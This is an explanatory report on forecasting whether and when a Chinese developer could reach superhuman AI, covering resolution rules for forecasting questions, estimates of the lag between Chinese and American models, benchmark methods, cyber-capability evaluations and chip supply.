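# Forecasting When China Might Reach Superhuman AI, and How Uncertain Such Forecasts Are

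## What would count as a Chinese breakthrough to superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has publicly shown such a system. Since January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a model close to the best American ones, governments, investors and researchers have argued about whether a Chinese developer could build superhuman AI, how soon, and whether outsiders would know in advance. The answer affects policy because many people in Washington think American companies can slow down for safety only as far as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

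### How developers build frontier models

These models are very large mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, the model answers questions, writes programs or works through long tasks, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to a good result. Both stages use compute, the computing power for training and running models, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Developers have quickly shifted compute towards post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early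 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

The United States has tried to hold China back by limiting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, through export controls that its allies partly share. Developers can get around a shortage of compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common across the industry, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that three American agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of doing it through unauthorised access. Beijing rejects the accusation.

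Researchers compare finished models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring key. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so some groups combine many benchmarks into one number. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the company Artificial Analysis has its own index. The frontier is the set of most capable models in the world at a given date.

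The main competitors at that frontier are three American companies: OpenAI with its GPT models, Anthropic with Claude, and Google with Gemini. Meta and xAI are not far behind. China has more developers, and their origins are more unusual. DeepSeek began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, and Zhipu, better known abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are technology giants. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A dozen or more other companies trail these five, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Meituan, a food-delivery company that in June 2026 released a model trained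 only on Chinese chips.

Most of these companies have made their best models open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. This makes Chinese progress fairly easy to inspect, but the companies don't have to keep releasing their weights. In November 2026, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only, and OhmyNews noted in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* that it came without benchmark scores or a stated size.

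### Arrival, order and suddenness

People who ask whether China is about to reach superhuman AI usually have one of three questions in mind: when a Chinese developer will have it (arrival), whether that will happen before anyone else has it (order), or whether it will come as a leap, with little warning (suddenness).

The lag is the number of months between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. If an American model scores 150 on some index in January and the first Chinese model to score 150 appears in August, the lag is seven months. 80,000 Hours put the actual lag at about six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned in late November 2026 that it could grow to nine. A leap is a jump well above the established Chinese trend that puts a Chinese system at or ahead of the frontier.

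Here is an invented history in which the three answers come apart:

- Through 2028 the best Chinese model trails the frontier by seven months.
- In March 2029 a Chinese company releases a model that beats every American one, though it is still well short of superhuman.
- By October 2029 American companies have retaken the lead, and the old lag returns.
- In June 2031 an American company builds superhuman AI.
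- In January 2032 a Chinese company does the same.

A Chinese breakthrough could mean that China reaches superhuman AI, that it gets there first, or that it makes a sudden leap. In a hypothetical case, China makes a sudden leap in March 2029 and reaches superhuman AI in January 2032, seven months after the United States. The arrival surprises nobody because the trend implied that gap. A forecaster who said in 2028 that China would leap ahead would be right, and so would a colleague who said that China would not be first to superhuman AI. They could argue for years without noticing that they agreed, because one was predicting a leap and the other the order of arrival.

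Suppose instead that the American companies stop work for a year from the middle of 2030, after an accident, while the Chinese companies continue at their old pace. The Chinese company still reaches superhuman AI in January 2032, but it is now first, without having made any leap. Which country gets there first depends on what both countries do, so a forecast about Chinese chips and engineers may establish when China will arrive without establishing whether it will be first.

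Surprise is also a poor guide to suddenness, because a release can astonish people who weren't paying attention and still be close to the trend. Gul thinks the large number of Chinese developers makes it more likely that one will surprise outsiders, and even experienced China watchers are often surprised. Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley in July 2026, when it ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. It never ranked first, and by September it was ninth, as The Korea Times reports, so it was not a leap by the definition above. The opposite case is more worrying. A developer could work quietly for two years, publish nothing, and then release a system far above anything it had shown before. The public record would then show a leap even if progress inside the company had been smooth.

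### Why the words need a test

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superhuman AI, which many sources call superintelligence, is much more capable. Some researchers expect it to follow AGI quickly because of automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI and each generation speeds up development of the next. This is an empirical claim, so it shouldn't be built into the definitions.

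Other definitions set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's scheme says a system reaches a level of AGI if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In 2024 an OpenAI employee claimed that the company already had AGI, defining it as "better than most humans at most tasks". Some surveys ask instead about high-level machine intelligence, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as unaided machines doing every task both better and more cheaply than people. A highly capable system that cost more to run than human workers would therefore not qualify. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold. The word has also become looser in politics, where President Trump uses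 it to mean AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

Two forecasters who both say "30% by 2030" may be talking about different events. They need a resolution rule, a stated test that lets a third person decide later whether the event happened. Without one, nobody can score the forecast, and a forecaster whose date has passed can always say that the real breakthrough is still to come. Good rules are hard to write. Even professionally written questions regularly end in disputes, and some have to be annulled. Three real questions show what tends to go wrong.

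### Three rules in use

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a long-standing question on "weakly general" AI. Its early version was Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and it required a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind used for an old competition, the Loebner Prize;
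- score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus says that a typical college-educated human could easily do all of this. A system could therefore meet the question's criteria without being able to run a laboratory or argue a case in court, let alone do either better than the best humans.

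Such a system may not even be general. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, one side argued that nothing shows it would be good at any other task. The other side replied that if one unified system can pass four such different tests, it must have wide ability. That reply has some force, but the rule only rules out a bundle of separate specialised programs. A developer could still train one program hard on exactly these four tests. A strict judge could also reject a superhuman system on a technicality, because the rule allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data and a model trained on most of the web has very probably seen more than ten.

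The harder Metaculus question concerns the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy on the rival platform Manifold, preserves one version of the wording. In that version, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try their best to identify the machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. On a broad collection of exam questions, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* suggests that the 75% minimum had been dropped by March 2026, so a system with one very weak subject could still meet the exam requirement if its average was high enough.

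The strong question is much better than the weak one at identifying an important advance, but it does not test for superhuman AI as such, since a system could meet every condition without making a discovery. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the conditions will not deserve the name AGI. However, only a handful of people had traded, and the market's creator will decide by personal feeling, which is hardly a better rule. The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari could also delay the answer by years, because a system that outthinks every scientist would not qualify without a robot able to handle small parts. Differences like these change forecast dates a great deal. At one point in 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the weak question and November 2030 for the strong one.

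Both questions rely on public disclosure, which may be their most serious weakness when applied to China. Metaculus dates the event from the day someone publicly describes the system. If a Chinese company or ministry kept a superhuman system secret for eighteen months, the recorded date would be eighteen months late, and if it never disclosed the system, there would be no date. Both questions also accept a confident, credible statement by the developers in place of a demonstration, which leaves room for exaggeration.

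The third rule relies on an official announcement instead of technical tests. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has...* (2025) used this rule, with a deadline of 31 July 2026. To resolve Yes, it required an official source, speaking in an official capacity, to claim that the government or an organisation in its own country had achieved AGI, and to use that term. A Chinese official's statement that "DeepSeek has created AGI" would have counted. Casual remarks, references to "superintelligence" and an official's admission that another country had achieved AGI would not have counted.

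The advantage of this rule is that anyone can check a speech, but it measures politics. A government that wanted prestige, or a higher share price for its national champion, could trigger it with a false claim, because the rule explicitly excludes expert disagreement from consideration. The result would be No if a government had a real system but hid it, or announced it in different words. Officials in Beijing would presumably say *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and the rule does not mention translations. A rule based on the word "superintelligence" might work even less well in China. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously as a goal, but not yet anything beyond it.

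How the RAND question resolved is unconfirmed, and it would be a mistake to assume it resolved No. The programme has closed, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive preserves results for 298 of its 409 questions. A related Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, resolved No. That result is evidence about what companies were willing to say that year, and only indirectly about what they had built.

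### Three questions that can be answered

A usable rule for superhuman AI has to test the ability directly and count systems that become known only later. It should also require a single system to have that ability. Gul suggests that China may never produce a single leading company and that different companies will each beat American companies at something different, as ByteDance has tried to do in video. Ten such specialised systems could matter enormously, but they would not add up to a superhuman AI.

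> *Arrival*: On what date will a developer headquartered in China first have a single AI system that, without human help, does better than the best human specialists at nearly all intellectual work?

"Nearly all" means at least nine in ten of a broad list of professions and research fields, tested on new tasks that need no physical action and judged by experts who don't know whose work they are reading. A system counts regardless of its cost, the location of its chips, or how the developer obtained it, even if it is a stolen copy. The breakthrough date is the day the system could first do this, even if the proof appears later. To assign a probability, forecasters set a deadline, such as the end of 2030, and wait two more years before recording a No, so that there is some time for a secret system to become known.

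> *Order*: Will the first system anywhere in the world to pass that test belong to a developer with its headquarters in China?

The same judges and dating method apply. If an American company passes in secret and a Chinese one passes in public a month later, the answer is No, regardless of press coverage at the time.

The *suddenness* question is whether, by the end of 2030, a Chinese system will match or beat the best ECI score from any other country while exceeding the previous two years' trend for the best Chinese models by at least six months of normal progress.

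The second condition excludes cases where American companies stall and Chinese ones catch up at their usual speed. If Epoch AI stops computing the index, the closest successor takes its place. A system can pass this test and still be far from superhuman, as in the hypothetical leap of March 2029, so a leap counts as a sudden Chinese breakthrough to superhuman AI only if the system that makes it also passes the arrival test.

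## Measuring how far Chinese models are behind

Forecasters have to measure how far Chinese models are behind before predicting that a Chinese developer will overtake American ones, because the lag determines how large a jump that would take. The lag is simple to define, but measuring it requires deciding which American model matches the best Chinese one. Published estimates for the spring of 2026 alone ranged from about two months to ten.

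### Matching dates on the capabilities index

Epoch AI computes the lag between the two countries from its capabilities index, the ECI. The scale has no natural zero. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. The calculation runs day by day from 2023:

1. Take the best Chinese model available on that day and note its score.
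2. Go back through the history of the American leaders to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
3. Count the months from that day to the day in question.

The average lag over all days is seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

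A lag computed this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. At the end of 2025, for example, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was more than eight months and still growing. Someone could therefore make the lag look large or small by choosing a date just before or just after a Chinese release. Averaging the lag over many days mostly prevents this.

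The one-point tolerance can change the estimated lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scores 146.6 in a later table from Epoch AI, where o3 scores 147.3. Without the tolerance, GLM-5 had not caught up with o3, which was already ten months old. With the tolerance, GLM-5 counts as level with o3, and the lag is measured from the release of the next American model that is clearly better. If that model is GPT-5, the lag shrinks to six months. This change depends on a difference of 0.7 points, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

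### Estimating ability from right and wrong answers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, measures AI models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Marks alone cannot rank pupils who sat different papers, because one paper may have been harder. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

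In the version CAISI uses, a model with ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The probability of success, p, is one half when a model's ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. It approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

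CAISI converts these abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds. In its evaluation of May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12.5. On any given task, then, GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of success. What that means for the chance of success depends on how hard the task is for V4 Pro:

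| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

CAISI's benchmark results give smaller ratios than these odds. On PortBench, a programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. Some shrinkage is normal, because a benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. Some may also occur because the formula fits imperfectly.

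CAISI converts points to months by plotting each model's ability against its release date. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performs about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI puts the lag at eight months. If GPT-5 does belong at about 800 points, OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the other 460 points, so the American odds were tripling a little faster than every four months.

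### How solid the eight months are

One weakness of this estimate is that the formula gives each model a single ability, as if skill at mathematics and skill at programming rose together. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. A single number for V4 Pro has to be a compromise between those results, so it depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine it lists for V4 Pro, so it probably counts for as much as all three mathematics tests together. If the puzzles counted for less, the estimated lag would presumably be shorter.

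CAISI's scores also differ from those published elsewhere. A reader of Ihle and colleagues' *How far behind are open models* (2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 79% on ARC-AGI-2, while the test's organisers scored it at 85%. CAISI explains that it averages the tasks differently. This need not disadvantage DeepSeek, since the American models come out lower too, but nobody can safely mix CAISI's scores with those on other leaderboards. CAISI also wrote PortBench and keeps the tasks secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. And because CAISI belongs to the government department that administers the export controls, sceptics in Beijing could easily question its impartiality.

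Several facts support CAISI's estimate of eight months, however. CAISI committed to its tests in advance rather than picking them by their results. It ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to rule out a faulty installation. The estimate is also close to Epoch's average of seven months, which comes from different tests and a different way of matching models. Both methods have flaws, but their close agreement makes the result more convincing than either would be alone.

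### Four months or six and a half

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a shorter lag, estimating that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January. In the same analysis, it put the average gap at eight ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which looks inconsistent with a four-month lag. The frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so eight points would take 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

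Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. An ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results, recomputes the index, and repeats this many times. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these repetitions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, in November 2025. But Kimi's confidence interval is almost eleven points wide, so it very probably beats Gemini 3 Pro in more than 5% of repetitions. In that case, Kimi counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag is measured from a later American model.

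Epoch reports that its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Six months is nearly the figure the conversion gives, and the small difference is unsurprising when progress comes in uneven steps. Four months is a fair estimate of how recent a closed model could be and still be no better than the best open one, allowing for measurement error. Forecasters usually want to know how long ago the frontier was at the present Chinese level, and six months is the better estimate of that.

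The estimate is also for open-weight models, which are not the same group as Chinese models. The two groups overlap heavily, because most leading Chinese models are open and the American leaders are closed, but some models belong to only one. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are open-weight and American. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus are Chinese, but customers can use them only through Alibaba's servers. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would fall to zero without any Chinese progress. The lag would overstate how far behind China was if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

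Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over nearly the same period. The rule for ties probably accounts for part of this difference, but part of it is real. When Ihle and colleagues restricted their analysis of open-weight models to Chinese ones, they found almost the same lag from July 2024 onwards, but a notably longer one before that, when Meta's Llama models were the strongest open-weight models.

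### Tests the developers could see

In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. That gap is the low end of the range from two months to ten. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported and estimated a gap of eight months for the same model. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

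Two months later, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its new GLM-5.2 between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured its PortBench score at 42%, well below that of the older Opus 4.6.

Ihle and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

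The usual explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to the public tests. They may accidentally leave test questions in the training data, or keep adjusting a model until its published scores look good. Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this, and lists it as one reason its own figure may be too low.

But there are other explanations, and some of them would make the private lag too long:

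- Private tests differ from public ones in more than secrecy. All three of the benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues class as reasoning tests are private, so their data can't separate the effect of keeping questions secret from the effect of asking harder or stranger ones.
- Testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host can make a model worse without anyone noticing.
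- Some private tests are less private for American companies. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI questions have passed through the companies' servers during testing.
- Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, and the more models they run, the likelier it is that a lucky score crosses a threshold early.

The hosting problem cannot explain the PortBench results, because CAISI ran the Chinese models itself. Tuning to public tests therefore seems to explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because American companies have more business customers and more varied data to learn from, though they call this speculation. The arrival test for superhuman AI requires new tasks, so the lag of eight to ten months on unseen questions is more relevant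 to it than the lag of four to six months on familiar ones, even if the higher estimate is somewhat too high.

### Hacking tests and the unevenness of Kimi K3

More evaluators have measured the lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, than in any other field. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute puts less weight on the network result because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

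Other cyber estimates fall in or near this range. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* relays Jack Clark's summary of a study that put GLM-5 5.7 months behind the closed frontier on tasks that security professionals had timed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a cyber-skills version of its index. The same page gives about seven months for a very different test, reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

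Kimi K3's lag is harder to estimate. Its third place on the general Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 suggests a very short lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes published a week after the model's release, suggests a longer one. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can produce working attacks on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

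K3 was nonetheless a large improvement on GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier and had reached step 11. On the simulated network, K3 closed about a third of the distance between GLM-5.2 and the American leaders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but that it produced no verified solution on the hardest set of problems. The two institutes call their results preliminary and do not give a lag in months, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. A forecaster who had seen only K3's general ranking in July would have thought China nearly level, while one who had seen only its hacking tests would have thought China well behind.

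### Why 3% and seven months can both be right

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has reported a gap of only 3% between American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also gives around 3%, and calls it the lowest on record. A percentage difference between scores depends on which tests go into the score and where the scale starts, so these figures don't necessarily contradict estimates that measure the gap in months.

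When two models both score near the top of a test, their scores can't differ much, however much better one model may be. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro averaged 96.3% over three mathematics competitions and GPT-5.5 averaged 98.3%, so the Chinese model was 2% worse. Over ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a set of hacking challenges, they averaged 41% and 76%, so the Chinese model was 46% worse. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5 to 10% without a particular prompt from Z.ai, which is more than the reported gap in mathematics between the two countries.

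The starting point of the scale is just as arbitrary. Eight ECI points are about 5% of the best American score in the spring of 2026, which was 159. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150 and kept the distances between models the same, those eight points would be 14%. The lag in months would not change, because it depends only on when each side's models reached a given level. Months are therefore the better unit for forecasting dates, since converting a 3% gap into a date requires knowing how fast that score has been rising.

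### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, and they date each model from its release. Companies usually have a model for some time before they release it. If American companies hold their models for three months on average and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, a public lag of seven months means a true lag of nine, because the American delay adds three months and the Chinese delay subtracts one.

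ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month gap, a figure it presents as a personal estimate. Adding time seems right for 2026, but the amount is mostly guesswork because no company publishes when it finished training a model.

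The correction could also change sign. A Chinese developer that stopped releasing models would appear to fall further behind each month, however capable its internal models were. Even released models can be missing from the measurements. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by May 2026, had no ECI score in Epoch's May table because Epoch can only score models with enough public benchmark results.

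### Whether the lag is growing

Four series of measurements have an earlier and a later reading, and they disagree about the direction:

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight, general | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Longer |
| Ihle and colleagues, open-weight, general | Smallest around January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private (2026) | Longer |
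| CAISI, best Chinese models, general | 8 months (April 2026) | About 6 months (June 2026) | Shorter |
| UK AISI, open-weight, cyber | 6–10 months (January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (April to June 2026) | Shorter |

CAISI's evaluations are weak evidence that China narrowed the gap by two months between April and June. The later estimate is based on GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. But the July list of tests no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests with results for both. The change of tests probably accounts for some of the apparent gain. CAISI's evaluations don't show a steady Chinese acceleration either, since in late 2025 CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model.

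The rise in Epoch's estimate of the lag from three months to four is no more reliable, since it compares an average over almost three years with an average over five months. Epoch's scores for individual models suggest that the gap changed little in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi gained 3.4 points between K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, or about 15 points a year, the same rate as the frontier. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best American score. Three days later, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8 points.

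The British finding that the cyber lag shrank has better support, because the institute used its own tests throughout. However, the institute warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A lag in months measures how long ago the leading models had the abilities Chinese models have now, so it cannot show how long China will take to match today's leading model. If the leading models start improving faster, the lag can stay at seven months while the gap in ability grows.

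The gap may have been widening in the autumn. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race* reported scores of 58 for the leading Claude model and 46 for a Kimi model, a gap of 12 points, after Artificial Analysis switched to harder questions that developers had not seen. On 27 November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18. If both pairs of scores come from the same edition of the index, Claude gained seven points and Kimi gained one, but it is not clear that they do, and the newsletter is a weak source. The nine-month figure in the Tom's Hardware headline is a projection, so it does not settle whether the gap widened, and no evaluation from December is known.

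We cannot tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking at the end of 2026, because the reported changes are no larger than the differences produced by using different methods. The size of the lag is clearer, and about seven months is a reasonable working estimate for publicly released models. Anything from four to ten months is defensible, depending on which tests are used and how ties are counted.

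## What chips, people and copied outputs allow Chinese developers to do

Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, even though Chinese developers have far less compute. Whether the lag stays about the same depends on how they have managed this and which of their inputs the United States could take away.

### How much compute each country has

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, began shipping in 2022, and a chip that performs half as many operations per second counts as half an H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts chips by location, estimates that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. That is about a sevenfold American advantage. An older estimate from the AI Futures Project,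 a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, gave the United States 75% and China 15% in 2024, a fivefold advantage. The advantage is larger when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when five American companies held 71%, about fourteen times as much.

China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's estimate that 660,000 smuggled ones made up about a third of the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, which is roughly consistent with a Chinese share of 10%.

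The American advantage is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents, more than that world total, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000. If China added only Huawei's chips and the United States got 72% of Nvidia's, the American advantage would be about tenfold by the end of the year. Chips from other Chinese makers would lower that figure, and chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would raise it.

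### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap soon

Huawei makes about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, compared with almost four times for the average Nvidia chip.

Epoch thinks a shortage of fast memory is currently holding Huawei back. A processor sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. China makes little of it. By Epoch's estimate, half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile will probably run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten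 times China's own supply of HBM in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee about a different bottleneck, the factories that make the processors. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to print each layer in several passes on older machines, which ruins more chips and raises costs. SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their advanced output fivefold within one or two years. If Chan is right, this increase would help a great deal, but if Epoch is right, many of the extra processors would have no suitable memory. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, and the weakness of the processors to matter more after that. In 2030, the factories that supply Nvidia will still fit about twice as many transistors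 into the same area as Chinese factories do.

Chinese chips may also be unable to train a leading model at all. DeepSeek tried to train one on Huawei chips in 2025 and failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Meituan claims to have trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

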